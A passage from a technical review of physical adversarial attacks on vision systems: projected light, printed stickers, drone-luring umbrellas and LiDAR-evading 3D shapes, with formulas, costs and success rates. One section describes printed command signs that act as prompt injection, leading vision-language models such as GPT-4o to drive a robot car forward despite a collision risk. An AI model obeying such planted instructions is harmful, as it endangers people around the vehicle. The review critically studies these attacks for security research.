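The attacker sends colour $f$ to the projector. $M$ describes the projector's response, which is nonlinear, so doubling the number in the image file does not double the light. The three-by-three matrix $V$ describes how the surface and camera mix red, green and blue, and $b$ is the light already present. $V$ and $b$ can differ from point to point, so the formula works for a patterned surface.

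The attacker can estimate all of this from six photographs of the scene under known projections. The attacker then computes the pattern and projects it once, whereas some earlier methods required the attacker to project, photograph and correct it repeatedly. The equipment was a camera, a laptop and a projector with a total light output of 3,600 lumens. Most of the reported attacks were white-box.

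In the main experiment, the researchers tried to make two image classifiers give a particular wrong label to four household objects. They succeeded in 31 of 64 attempts: all 16 for a cardigan, 8 of 16 for a ball, 4 of 16 for a mug and 3 of 16 for a teddy bear. The formula helps explain why the results varied so much between objects. On some surfaces, many different projected colours produce nearly the same recorded colour, so the attacker can do little to change the image. A bright red shirt is difficult because its red is already close to the maximum the camera can record, and an apple is difficult because it is shiny.

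The work on colour correction made the attack more successful. With a book as the object, OPAD produced the chosen wrong label for 10 of 15 targets, compared with 3 for an earlier method that applied one colour correction to the whole scene. Outdoors, OPAD also made a classifier label a metal stop sign as a 30 speed-limit sign.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues acknowledge that the attack cannot be invisible. The projector first has to light the whole object evenly so that it can darken some parts by shining less light on them. The pattern must also be strong enough to remain effective despite the losses on the way to the camera. A passer-by would see that the object was oddly lit but might not guess why.

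### Curved surfaces

A projected pattern also bends when it lands on a car body rather than a flat traffic sign. Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, added a second model to account for this bending. They projected a checkerboard onto the target, marked by hand where its corners landed, and used those points to calculate how any other image would warp. They assumed the attacker had white-box knowledge and an identical object to practise on, which for a real attack could mean finding or buying another car of the same make and model.

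Their projector cost about $740, but their car was a toy at one-tenth scale. They describe traffic cones as a possible target without testing any. The headline success rate of 100% applies to YOLOv3 in the dimmest light, from nearly straight behind. The averages over all viewing angles at 1.5 metres are much lower:

| Ambient light | YOLOv3, attack / no attack | Mask R-CNN, attack / no attack |
|---|---|---|
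| 100 lux | 59% / 0% | 46% / 26% |
| 200 lux | 31% / 0% | 36% / 30% |
| 500 lux | 23% / 0% | 18% / 25% |

The percentages are the share of frames in which the detector missed the toy car. Mask R-CNN often missed the car without an attack, and in the brightest setting it missed the car less often with the pattern than without it.

Zhou and colleagues say that 1.5 to 2.5 metres in their test simulates 15 to 25 metres on a road. The comparison holds for how large the car appears to the camera, but not for the light needed. A pattern on a full-sized car would cover 100 times the area, so the same brightness would take about 300,000 lumens. The $44,379 projector mentioned above produces 12,000. A darker road would need less, but neither this team nor Lovisotto's reported tests below 100 lux, although a projector is most useful to an attacker at night.

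### Faces

Several of these difficulties disappear when attackers project onto their own faces, because the target is close, fairly still and under their control. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Arora and colleagues, 2020), a study from the payments company Visa, used a webcam and an ordinary projector. The attacker first calibrates position, by matching a few points on the face between the camera's view and the projector's, and then calibrates colour. After that, the same setup can produce patterns for impersonating different people, and each pattern requires only a photograph of the person.

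To make this quick enough to do live, the researchers averaged the shifted, turned and resized versions of the face into one picture and optimised on that and the original, instead of calculating the error separately for each version.

The test used 50 volunteers in a room with fixed lighting. Each moved their head naturally for about 30 seconds, and an impersonation counted as a success if any frame matched the victim. The matchers were set so that only one in 10,000 comparisons between different people would pass.

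| System | Attacker's knowledge | Impersonated one fixed celebrity | Avoided recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (open source) | White-box | 23 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| SphereFace (open source) | White-box | 21 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| Unnamed commercial system | Black-box, with FaceNet as surrogate | 15 of 25 | 7 of 10 |

The plain ghost image matched the chosen person much less often, even at a setting 100 times more lenient. The two studies used different systems and people, so the comparison is rough, but a computed pattern seems to give much better control over who the system identifies the attacker as. The attacker still has to stand in front of a projector with coloured light on their face, which should alert any guard.

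### Learning the pattern at the scene

All these methods rely on predicting what the camera will record. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that doesn't need this prediction. It projects a pattern onto the real object, photographs the result, adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's confidence, and repeats, so the search accounts for the surface and lighting from the start.

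Their tests with printed patches gave them good reason to try this. Inserting the patches into images by computer lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but the same patches printed on an industrial machine worth about $35,000 lowered it only to 0.90.

On several objects, learning the pattern at the scene worked much better than those prints. With a single camera lens, YOLOv3's confidence in a stop sign fell to 0, while the printed patch left it at 1.00. Surface colour mattered again. The attack removed all of the detector's confidence on white, light grey and yellow cups, but only 45% on a blue cup. Outdoors, another detector's confidence in a parked car fell from 0.95 to 0, and its confidence in a stop sign fell from 0.95 to 0.39. Each outdoor figure comes from one reported run.

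The attack did best near the distance where detection fails anyway, so the distance results are less impressive than they look. The median drop in confidence for a model car rose from under 1% at half a metre to 77% at 1.5 metres, but beyond 1.5 metres the detector didn't find the car even without a pattern.

Biton and colleagues list a projector, a camera and a line of sight among the attacker's needs, but do not say what access the attacker has to the detector. The two existing attacks they adapted normally compute gradients, which requires a copy of the detector or a surrogate. The method also exposes the attacker more than the others, which allow the pattern to be computed at home. Here someone has to stay near a parked car and project changing patterns onto it until one works. The resulting pattern is fitted to that car, surface and light, so it is less reusable elsewhere. In the cost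 formula, the method moves effort from preparation to deployment.

### Lasers and flashing lights

A laser or a flashing lamp can cost less than a projector and needs no colour model, but the attacker has much less influence over the error. Gnanasambandam and colleagues object that an earlier attack, which put a strong laser beam across the scene, could cause a wrong answer but did not let the attacker choose which one. Other researchers have aimed infrared lasers at traffic signs, with the advantage that people cannot see the light.

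Emergency lights may be the simplest example. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) began *PaniCar* with 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They fitted emergency lights from online shops to ordinary cars, filmed the cars with the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance products, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and ran the footage through four open-source detectors. In the Tesla footage, confidence that there was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on, it repeatedly dipped below 0.4 on three of the detectors, in time with the flashes.

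The effect was strongest in the dark and varied with the lamp. One detector still found the car in 90% of frames at a confidence of 0.9 or more with blue lights, but its confidence fell below 0.4 in a fifth of frames with red and blue lights. Tracking software did not make up for the missed detections.

An attacker could use such lights to hide a parked car from the model without knowing anything about it, but an attentive driver would almost certainly notice a car with flashing lights on its roof. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't explain the Tesla crashes, because they had Tesla's camera but not its detector. The US road safety regulator told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights.

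### What the extra knowledge buys

| Study | Light source | Calibration | Knowledge assumed | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Projector, about $1,500 | 27 colours, a few minutes | White-box or surrogate | Academic networks; Google Vision |
| Gnanasambandam and colleagues | 3,600-lumen projector | Six photographs per scene | Mostly white-box | Academic classifiers |
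| Zhou and colleagues | Projector, about $740 | Colours, and points marked by hand | White-box | Academic detectors |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Ordinary projector | Position and colour, once per location | White-box or surrogate | Open-source and commercial face recognition |
| Biton and colleagues | Projectors of 1,800 to 6,000 lumens | None beforehand; the search runs at the target | Not stated | Academic detectors |
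| Feldman and colleagues | Emergency lights from online shops | None | None | Product cameras with academic detectors |

Projectors for computed patterns cost about as much as those for plain phantoms, as expected if the medium determines the price of equipment. The extra knowledge lets the attacker hide a real object and sometimes choose which wrong label it gets. The change can also be harder for a person to interpret, because blotches of light on a stop sign do not look like a deliberate picture of anything.

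Computing the pattern takes only ten minutes on a graphics card, plus a few minutes of calibration, and Lovisotto and colleagues published their code, which a newcomer could build on. Knowing which network to compute the pattern against is harder. The two commercial tests, on Google Vision and the face recognition system, suggest that a public surrogate is sometimes good enough. None of these studies tested a computed projection on the detector inside a driver-assistance product, although plain phantoms have fooled two such products.

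A computed projection also keeps most of the disadvantages of a plain one. The attacker still needs dim light and a position near the target, and must now keep the pattern aligned for seconds rather than a fraction of a second. That may be acceptable to an attacker who wants one particular car to miss a stop sign at dusk, but one who doesn't care which cars miss it would probably do better with a sticker, which also works in bright daylight.

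## What does it take to print a patch or a false sign?

Printing is the cheapest part of a printed attack. Brown, Mané and colleagues printed one of the first adversarial patches on a standard colour printer (*Adversarial Patch*, 2017). Kalidasu and Ganapathy paid a professional print studio roughly $50 (*Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, 2026). The projectors in the previous section cost many times as much.

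Finding a pattern to print accounts for most of the expense. The attacker needs a model to compute it against, photographs of the target under different conditions, and working code.

### One sticker for any background

Brown and colleagues wanted a sticker that would work whatever else the camera could see. They solved

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(y^* \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big] .$$

Here $p$ is the patch and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants. The function $A$ pastes the patch into a photograph $x$ at a random place $l$, with a random rotation and size $t$. This is expectation over transformation (EOT), except that the average also runs over many photographs, so the patch can't depend on any particular background.

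In the best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labeled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, it labeled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The team had computed the patch against five classifiers at once, including VGG16, so this was a white-box test.

An ordinary picture of a toaster worked much less well as a patch than the computed pattern did. Plain phantoms did far better against sign detectors, probably because detectors and classifiers produce different kinds of output. A classifier gives the whole photograph one label, so a false object must produce a stronger response than everything else in it, and the network responds more strongly to the computed pattern than to real things. A detector lists each object separately, so a plain picture only has to be recognisable. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report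 a toaster patch as a toaster and detect the rest of the scene as usual, in which case the patch could not hide a stop sign.

They also tried the printed patch on a phone app they had not used in the search. The patch had some success, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The team suggested that printing errors, which they had not allowed for, might explain the limited success. The app's unfamiliar network could explain it just as well.

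### Colours, masks and smoothness

EOT prepares a pattern for changes of viewpoint and light, but the pattern also has to get through the printer. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore added a penalty called the non-printability score, which other researchers had devised for patterned glasses frames that fooled face recognition:

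$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p \in R(\delta)} \;\prod_{p' \in P} \lvert \hat p - p' \rvert .$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern and $P$ is the set of colours the printer can reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies its distances from all the colours in $P$. If the colour matches a printable one, that distance is zero, so the product is zero. The search therefore favours colours that will print as intended.

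The attacker must also decide where the pattern may go. A digital attack can change every pixel in an image, but nobody can repaint the sky behind a stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues used a mask, a grid with ones where the sticker may go and zeros everywhere else. Their full method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda \lVert M\cdot\delta \rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[\,J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)\big] .$$

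The change to the sign is $\delta$ and the mask is $M$. The first term keeps the change small. In the last term, $x_i$ is a picture of the sign, $T_i$ turns and scales the sticker to match the sign in that picture, and $J$ is low when the network $f$ gives the label the attacker wants.

Some of the pictures were real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, because the team thought that computer-generated variations alone would miss some physical effects. An attacker would therefore have to take such photographs before computing the pattern. The position of the mask also mattered, so the team first computed a pattern over the whole sign to find the areas where the network was most vulnerable, then confined the stickers to those areas.

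Many methods also penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, as the projection attacks did, because fine speckle may disappear in the print. RP2's formula has no such term, but its final design was a set of black and white stickers, which are easy to print and don't depend on fine speckle or exact shades.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues tested RP2 on two sign classifiers they had built themselves. The "poster" in the table is a printed sign that covers the entire real one.

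| Classifier | Print | Stationary camera | Camera in a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Black and white stickers | 100% | 84.8% of frames |
| GTSRB-CNN | Stickers | 80% | 87.5% of frames |

The LISA-CNN classifier classified the stop sign with stickers as a 45 mph speed limit sign, including in tests from a moving car. The team designed the stickers to look like graffiti so that people who noticed them would not be suspicious.

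The attacker in these tests had white-box access. Eykholt and colleagues justified this partly by arguing that an attacker could reverse engineer a vehicle's systems to get a close approximation of its model. They did not attempt this, and although it may be possible, it would cost far more than the stickers.

The networks were also easier targets than a car's whole vision system because they only classified cropped pictures of signs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, reported that several studies had found such altered signs did not then endanger object detectors, which are more common in autonomous vehicles than classifiers. It also noted that other attacks did fool detectors. Researchers have since tried stickers of this kind on production cars without having access to their models.

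### Making the print less noticeable

A sticker has to stay up for some time to be useful to the attacker, so people have time to notice it. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the pattern away from the part of a sign that drivers look at. Their patch is a thin ring around the edge of the sign that covers less than 10% of the image on average and leaves the number or arrow in the middle untouched.

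A second neural network generates the ring from the sign's colours and texture. The search penalises visible colour differences from the sign, abrupt jumps between pixels, and extreme colours, which print badly. The team suggests that attackers could produce such rings in quantity because signs have standard shapes and sizes.

For the physical test, the team printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and at angles of up to 15 degrees to either side. They cropped the photographs and ran them through four classifiers. The pattern fooled the network it was computed for in 78.3% of cases, and the other three in 43.3%, 46.7% and 51.7%.

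An attacker who doesn't know the target network may get lower transfer rates than these, because the team trained all four networks on the same collection of signs and a carmaker's network may have less in common with them. Success also fell with distance, even within the metre and a half tested, which the team attributed partly to the small prints. The tests did not include a full-sized sign, a car or a detector.

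The evidence that people would overlook the ring is also weak. The team used image-similarity formulas instead of asking drivers. On one of these measures, the conspicuous style of patch that Brown and colleagues introduced scored better than the ring (0.959 against 0.929), though drivers might well find the patch more noticeable.

#### Pictures on the road

Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, relied on viewing angle instead. They stretched a picture of a car and laid it flat on the road, so that it looked like a real car from the right position and distorted from elsewhere. Pavement artists use the same technique. The printed image is close to a plain picture, but they used a surrogate detector, YOLOv2, to choose the position and proportions that worked best.

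All the driving tests took place in the CARLA simulator. In clear weather, the illusion began to work within about ten metres of the camera and succeeded in every frame at seven to eight metres. Rain made it less reliable. The illusion also worked on four detectors that the team had not used in the search, although RetinaNet reached a 100% success rate only at six metres.

Shuvo and Hossain call the method simple and cheap, but give no price. Their own geometry suggests that a print could be very large. Suppose the camera is at height $H$ and the false car should appear $d$ metres ahead, $w$ metres wide and $h$ metres tall. A line from the camera over the top of the imaginary car meets the road some distance behind it, so the picture has to be this long and, at the far end, this wide:

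$$L = \frac{d\,h}{H-h}, \qquad w_{\text{far}} = \frac{w\,H}{H-h} .$$

Suppose a picture laid flat on the road has to look like a car 1.8 metres wide and one metre tall, eight metres from a camera mounted 1.5 metres above the road. The picture would be 16 metres long and 5.4 metres wide at the far end, which is wider than an ordinary traffic lane. The print might still be affordable, but fixing it to the road without anyone noticing would be difficult.

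The short range could also work against the attacker. A car at 50 mph covers eight metres in about 0.36 seconds, and the Tesla in the phantom tests needed roughly 0.42 seconds to detect a false sign reliably, so a car with similar software might drive over the picture before reacting to it. Shuvo and Hossain argue instead that a car which sees the obstacle so late must brake hard because it has no time for a safe manoeuvre. The published success rate counts frames in which a detector made the error, so it doesn't show whether the car would brake.

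They also simulated cars that warn each other by radio. A false sighting by one car added emergency messages to the network, and the worst-case age of the safety information reaching the cars rose by 68–89%. If real connected cars behaved this way, one picture could affect cars whose cameras never captured it.

### How much skill does the search take?

Kalidasu and Ganapathy wanted to know whether someone with little money and limited technical knowledge could mount a printed attack on a system that reads vehicle licence plates. They used a printed frame that surrounded the plate without covering it. They required the attack to be simple, legal on Texas roads and effective outdoors, with no access to the plate reader's software or hardware during the attack.

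The project cost less than $100, excluding the evaluation, and about half of that went to printing. Commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the code and suggested the two technical ideas that the authors count as their contributions. One person prepared the photographs in several hours.

In outdoor tests, the frame cut the number of correct readings by about half. Making the reader report a particular false number worked only about one time in seven. The attack was less effective at night under a camera flash, where one version of the frame improved the reader's performance.

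The study offers some evidence that expertise is becoming easier to obtain, which would lower this kind of attack's rating on the ISO/SAE scale. It is weaker evidence about complete beginners, because the two researchers knew what to ask for and how to test the result. Knowledge of the model still mattered as much as before. The plate reader was open source, so the researchers had its code and its weights, the numbers set during training. They designed the frame for one vehicle, one plate and one reader, and do not claim that it would work on others.

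The researchers did not test any commercial readers. They withheld their software, partly because someone might use an AI assistant to adapt it to commercial systems. Their claim that the frame is legal is based on their own interpretation of one state's law.

### An umbrella against commercial drones

Printed patterns have had some success against consumer products. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested patterned umbrellas on drones that automatically follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person in its video and adjusts its distance to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person were moving away. The umbrella's pattern makes the tracking network track only a small part of the umbrella, so the box shrinks and the drone approaches.

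The team used open-source tracking networks to compute the patterns and ordered the umbrellas from an online printing service. They then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the drones' own networks.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result in ten flights |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | Came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three; never within half a metre |
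| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Came within half a metre in six flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Came within half a metre in eight flights |

Nine metres was close enough for a net gun, which the team used to catch the Mini 4 Pro in a demonstration, and half a metre was close enough to hit the drone with the umbrella. Six successes in ten flights give only a rough estimate, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to nearly 90%. The flights are still system-level evidence because the drones changed where they flew.

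Only one of the patterns worked on the commercial drones. The others were just as cheap to print, but an attacker couldn't have known beforehand which one would transfer to the drones, so the preparation cost should include the patterns that failed.

The successful pattern looked a little like a standing person, so the attacker may not have needed to compute it. In tests on recorded video, the team also tried a photograph of the person being followed. On a score based on how far the box shrank, the photograph averaged 36.0%, a basic computed pattern 33.9% and an improved version 53.6%. In a new location, which is the more realistic case, the photograph scored 27.3% and the improved pattern 61.8%. But the umbrella that fooled the commercial drones carried a basic pattern, so a photograph might have worked just as well, though the table of commercial results doesn't include one.

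Xie and colleagues point out that stalkers also use these drones, so the person under the umbrella could be a victim trying to capture one rather than a criminal. In their survey of 200 people in the United States, about 79% saw nothing abnormal in using an umbrella on a dry day, and 5.9% found the pattern suspicious.

### Print without a computed pattern

An attacker who cannot get a model can print a simple image. The Mobileye 630 PRO, the add-on device in the earlier phantom tests, also recognised false signs printed on paper. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) started with a lottery advertisement whose winning numbers looked rather like speed-limit signs. They changed one number from 35 to 30, because the device recognises a 30 km/h sign but not a 35 km/h one. They fixed the print to the back of a car and followed the car around a closed car park.

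The device displayed a limit of 30 km/h in one demonstration and 50 km/h in another. The 50 was in the original advertisement, so the second demonstration required no alteration. This suggests that ordinary advertisements may sometimes cause the same error. Nassi and colleagues mention a Tesla that slowed for a Burger King sign, apparently after misclassifying it as a stop sign.

The necessary knowledge was easy to get, since the team could learn all of it by testing one device. As in the earlier experiments, the only effect was a wrong number on the display. The results do not include the number of drives the team made.

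#### Signs that give orders

A newer attack uses plain printed commands against robots and vehicles that rely on a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text. Such a model may treat a sign in the scene as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5, in systems for landing a drone, driving a car and finding a vehicle from the air.

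A sign with any suitable command is not always enough. In one driving scene, the model ignored a sign telling it to proceed because pedestrians were crossing, but obeyed the same word after the team changed the sign's colours. The method therefore builds a list of possible phrases, then tries combinations of wording and appearance on the model and keeps those that work across several images. The team compared the effects of wording and appearance, with these results for GPT-4o:

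| Task | Poorer wording, optimised appearance | Good wording, plain appearance | Both optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a drone | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| Driving | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |
| Finding a vehicle | 0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |

Wording mattered more than appearance in all three tasks. In the vehicle search, a good phrase in plain lettering did nearly as well as the fully optimised sign. (The paper's headline figure for that task is 95.5%, but its main results table gives 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL2.5.)

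For a physical test, the team put a small robot car behind another robot, so the right decision was to stop. They printed signs telling the car to proceed and photographed the scene from the car's camera under different conditions. GPT-4o chose to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the robot in front and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The figures for InternVL2.5 were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. In one answer, GPT-4o identified the collision risk but still chose to proceed because of the sign.

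Burbano and colleagues classify the attack as black-box because the attacker sees only the model's outputs. But the attacker also knows the task and the operator's standing instructions to the model, so gray-box may be a fairer description. The team found that white-box access brought no significant improvement, so an attacker can pay for ordinary queries to a commercial model instead of trying to steal one.

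These results do not show that cars on sale obey written commands. The driving system was a research design, the vehicle was a small robot, and OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-4o. People can also read the signs, which makes the attacker's purpose more obvious than a patch would. Some commands also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, which might help an attacker where few passers-by know the language.

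### Putting it up and leaving it there

A projector and a print expose the attacker in different ways. The table compares a projector on the ground, a print the attacker puts up, and an advertisement somebody else puts up.

| | Projected image | Sticker or false sign | Altered advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in daylight | Poor in most places | Good | Good |
| Power and operator | Needed throughout | Not needed | Not needed |
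| Vehicles exposed | Those that pass while it is on | All that pass until someone removes it | All that pass or follow the advertisement |
| Attacker's time at the site | The whole attack | Long enough to put it up | None |
| Evidence | Little at the scene | The print | The print, the altered file and possible traces of a break-in |

A sticker has the greatest advantage on a busy road by day, when thousands of cars may pass it. But the same cars tend to pass again, and a pattern that fails on one car will probably fail on others with the same software.

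Print loses some of its advantage at night because it needs an outside light source, and the wrong light can defeat it, as the licence-plate frame shows. The attacker also cannot switch a sticker on for one chosen car, as they can with a projector. An umbrella is easier to control because the attacker can fold it up and take it away, but they have to be there, in view of the target's camera.

Putting a sticker on a stop sign takes little skill and may not take long, but it is when a witness or a camera is most likely to catch the attacker. Nassi and colleagues propose to avoid that risk by breaking into a printing house's computer and altering an advertisement before it goes to press. The staff then print the false sign and other people put it up on a bus or billboard, without knowing what it contains.

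The researchers tested the altered advertisement but not the break-in. They argue that printing houses are easier to attack than digital billboards, whose owners have had more warning, but they don't test this claim. As with the hacked billboard, the attacker doesn't have to visit the roadside but needs the skill to break in. The attacker also can't control where or when the attack happens unless they know where the advertisement will appear. Somebody at the printing house or the lottery company may also check the winning numbers before the advertisement goes out.

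## What does it take to build a 3D object?

A printed pattern is flat, so a camera that approaches from the side records a squashed version of it or nothing. Printed patterns also have little effect on LiDAR, the laser sensor that companies such as Waymo and Baidu combine with cameras. It sends out infrared pulses and times their return to build a point cloud, a set of positions where the pulses hit something. Stickers change a stop sign's colours but not its shape, so its point cloud stays almost the same.

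A solid object can carry a pattern on every side, and its shape determines where the lidar's laser pulses land. But it requires work that a sticker doesn't. The attacker needs a digital model of the object, usually a mesh (a surface of small flat faces that meet at corner points), and software that predicts what each sensor would record from any position. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, point out that the search for an effective design typically takes thousands of rounds, and that nobody could realistically drive past a new version of the object after each one. Finally, the attacker has to make the object and get it to the road, and a metre-high cone is harder to carry unnoticed than a sticker.

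### A turtle, a baseball and a painted car

Athalye and colleagues computed only the colours of their 3D-printed objects and left the shapes alone. They treated the rendering of the object as one more random transformation in EOT. For any one viewpoint, the picture that the classifier receives is roughly

$$t(x) = M x + b .$$

Here $x$ is the texture, the colours of the object's surface laid out as a flat image. The matrix $M$ determines which parts of the texture appear at each pixel of the picture, and $b$ is the background. Because the formula uses only multiplication and addition, the software can easily calculate how a change of colour would affect the classifier's answer. It has to recalculate $M$ and $b$ for each new viewpoint.

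The team first tried this in simulation on ten models, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 randomly chosen wrong labels for each. The classifier gave the chosen label in 83.4% of views on average, which was lower than for the team's flat images, and the rate was much lower for some objects. The team then made a turtle and a baseball with commercial full-colour 3D printing and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints.

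| Object | Chosen label | Classifier gave the chosen label | Another wrong label | The right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised prints with ordinary colours every time. The turtle passed for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, so the caption to its picture in the paper overstates the result by claiming "at every viewpoint". The printer didn't reproduce colours consistently, so the search had to allow for colour errors, as it does for paper prints.

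Because the adversarial effect here comes entirely from the colours, an attacker could also apply them to an existing object, as vehicle camouflage does with a car. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, lists five methods from 2018 to 2022 that attack vehicle detection with surface patterns, but only one 3D-printed object, by Athalye and colleagues. It classifies the camouflage as a "sticker", which seems right in terms of fabrication, because the attacker needs paint or printed film and a car.

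The pattern would still cost more than one for a stop sign, because it covers several square metres and has to fit the curves of a particular car, which requires a 3D model of that car. It also has little effect on LiDAR, because the car underneath keeps its shape. A strangely painted car with a number plate is also easier to trace than a sticker.

### Hiding a car from LiDAR

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), an earlier paper by several members of Cao's team, changed the shape of an object instead of its colours. The researchers printed the object, drove a car with a LiDAR past it, and ran the recordings through the LiDAR software from Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving system. The software missed the object in all 36 frames, but it also missed a plain box in 6 of 18 frames. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a review,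 reports that the software failed to detect the computed objects only 71% of the time with white-box access, and that the method's success was low without it.

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed an object to sit on the roof of a car and make a LiDAR detector miss the whole car. They objected that the 2019 method had computed each object for a few specific frames, so those objects might not work in others. They designed their shape using 6,864 cars from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and tested it on 6,544 others.

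The search starts with a sphere. The software finds the roof of a recorded car, places the sphere on it, calculates where the laser pulses would hit, and adds those points to the recording. It then runs the detector and adjusts the corner points of the mesh to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(y,s)} -\,\mathrm{IoU}(y^*, y)\,\log(1-s) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2 .$$

A detector proposes many boxes for one car. Each proposed box is $y$, its confidence score is $s$, and $y^*$ is the true box. IoU (intersection over union) is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The first term is large when the detector is confident about a box that fits the car well. The search has to suppress every plausible box, because the detector will find the car if even one remains. The second term keeps the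 surface smooth, and $\delta_i$ is the distance from a corner point to the centre of its neighbours.

Tu and colleagues ran the search two ways, with gradients and with a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm keeps 16 candidate shapes, scores them on the detector, and produces new ones by mixing the better candidates and adding random changes. The two methods performed about equally well on the detector where the team compared them. Tu and colleagues call the genetic version black-box, but gray-box is more accurate because it needs the detector's boxes and confidence scores for thousands of trial scenes.

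The shape hid the car from one version of the PIXOR detector in 80.9% of cases, the source of the paper's headline figure of 80%. The rate was 57.5% for PointPillar and 32.3% for PointRCNN. PointRCNN was almost immune when the car was near the sensor, because a nearby car returns more points and each point can produce another bounding box. The attack would therefore be least effective against PointRCNN at short range, where a missed car does the most harm.

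The team also counted a car as hidden whenever no predicted box overlapped the true one with an IoU above 0.7. A car could therefore count as hidden even if the detector placed a box half a metre off, and that box could still make the vehicle brake.

The team did all of this in software. They say an attacker could 3D-print the shape, but they did not print it or give a price. The search allowed an object up to 1.4 metres long and wide and 1 metre high, about as bulky as a small sofa.

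The researchers put models of six everyday objects, including a sofa, on the car's roof, then let the search move each corner point of the models by up to 3 cm. The table shows how often PIXOR missed the car.

| Object on the roof | Ordinary shape | Altered shape |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% |
| Bicycle | 19.6% | 32.4% |
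| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% |

An attacker with an ordinary canoe and some rope would get nearly half the effect of the altered canoe, without a model, a printer or any code. Some of the altered objects' advantage may come from their angle and position rather than their shape, because the search could also turn them to any angle and shift them by up to 10 cm. An attacker can turn an ordinary object, such as a couch, for free.

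A carmaker can make the computed shape much less useful by retraining its detector. When Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with random shapes on the roofs of some of the cars, the attack's success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4%, even though they computed a new shape against the retrained detector. PIXOR still detected ordinary cars just as well. An attacker cannot tell from the outside whether a manufacturer has retrained its detector this way.

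### One cone for two sensors

A car with both sensors may still use its camera to detect the vehicle carrying the rooftop object. Cao and colleagues therefore looked for one shape that both sensors would miss. They chose a traffic cone because few people would wonder why it was in the road.

They started with a mesh of a normal cone, half a metre wide and a metre high, and solved

$$\min_{S'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\,\mathcal{L}_a(t(S')) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(S',S)\,\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta(S',S)\le\epsilon .$$

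$S$ is the normal cone, $S'$ is the altered one, and $t$ puts the cone at a random position and angle on a recorded road. For each placement, the software simulates the camera image and the laser points so that the two are consistent. $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the sum of the camera and LiDAR networks' confidence scores for an object being there. $\mathcal{L}_r$ penalises rough surfaces, which print badly, and any part of the cone that is below the road. The last condition limits how far each corner point can move, to 2 cm in each dimension in most tests.

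The LiDAR half of the problem was difficult because Apollo's software doesn't give the network individual points. It divides space into cells and records facts about each one, such as its number of points and their average height. A point is either in a cell or outside it, so moving it slightly usually changes nothing, and the search has no gradient to follow. Cao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer with a gradual one. Ordinary interpolation was too inaccurate. It gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 for a point that lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 cell widths from the centre of its cell along the three axes, when the right answer is 1. They used a steeper curve, which gave almost exactly 1 and still provided a gradient.

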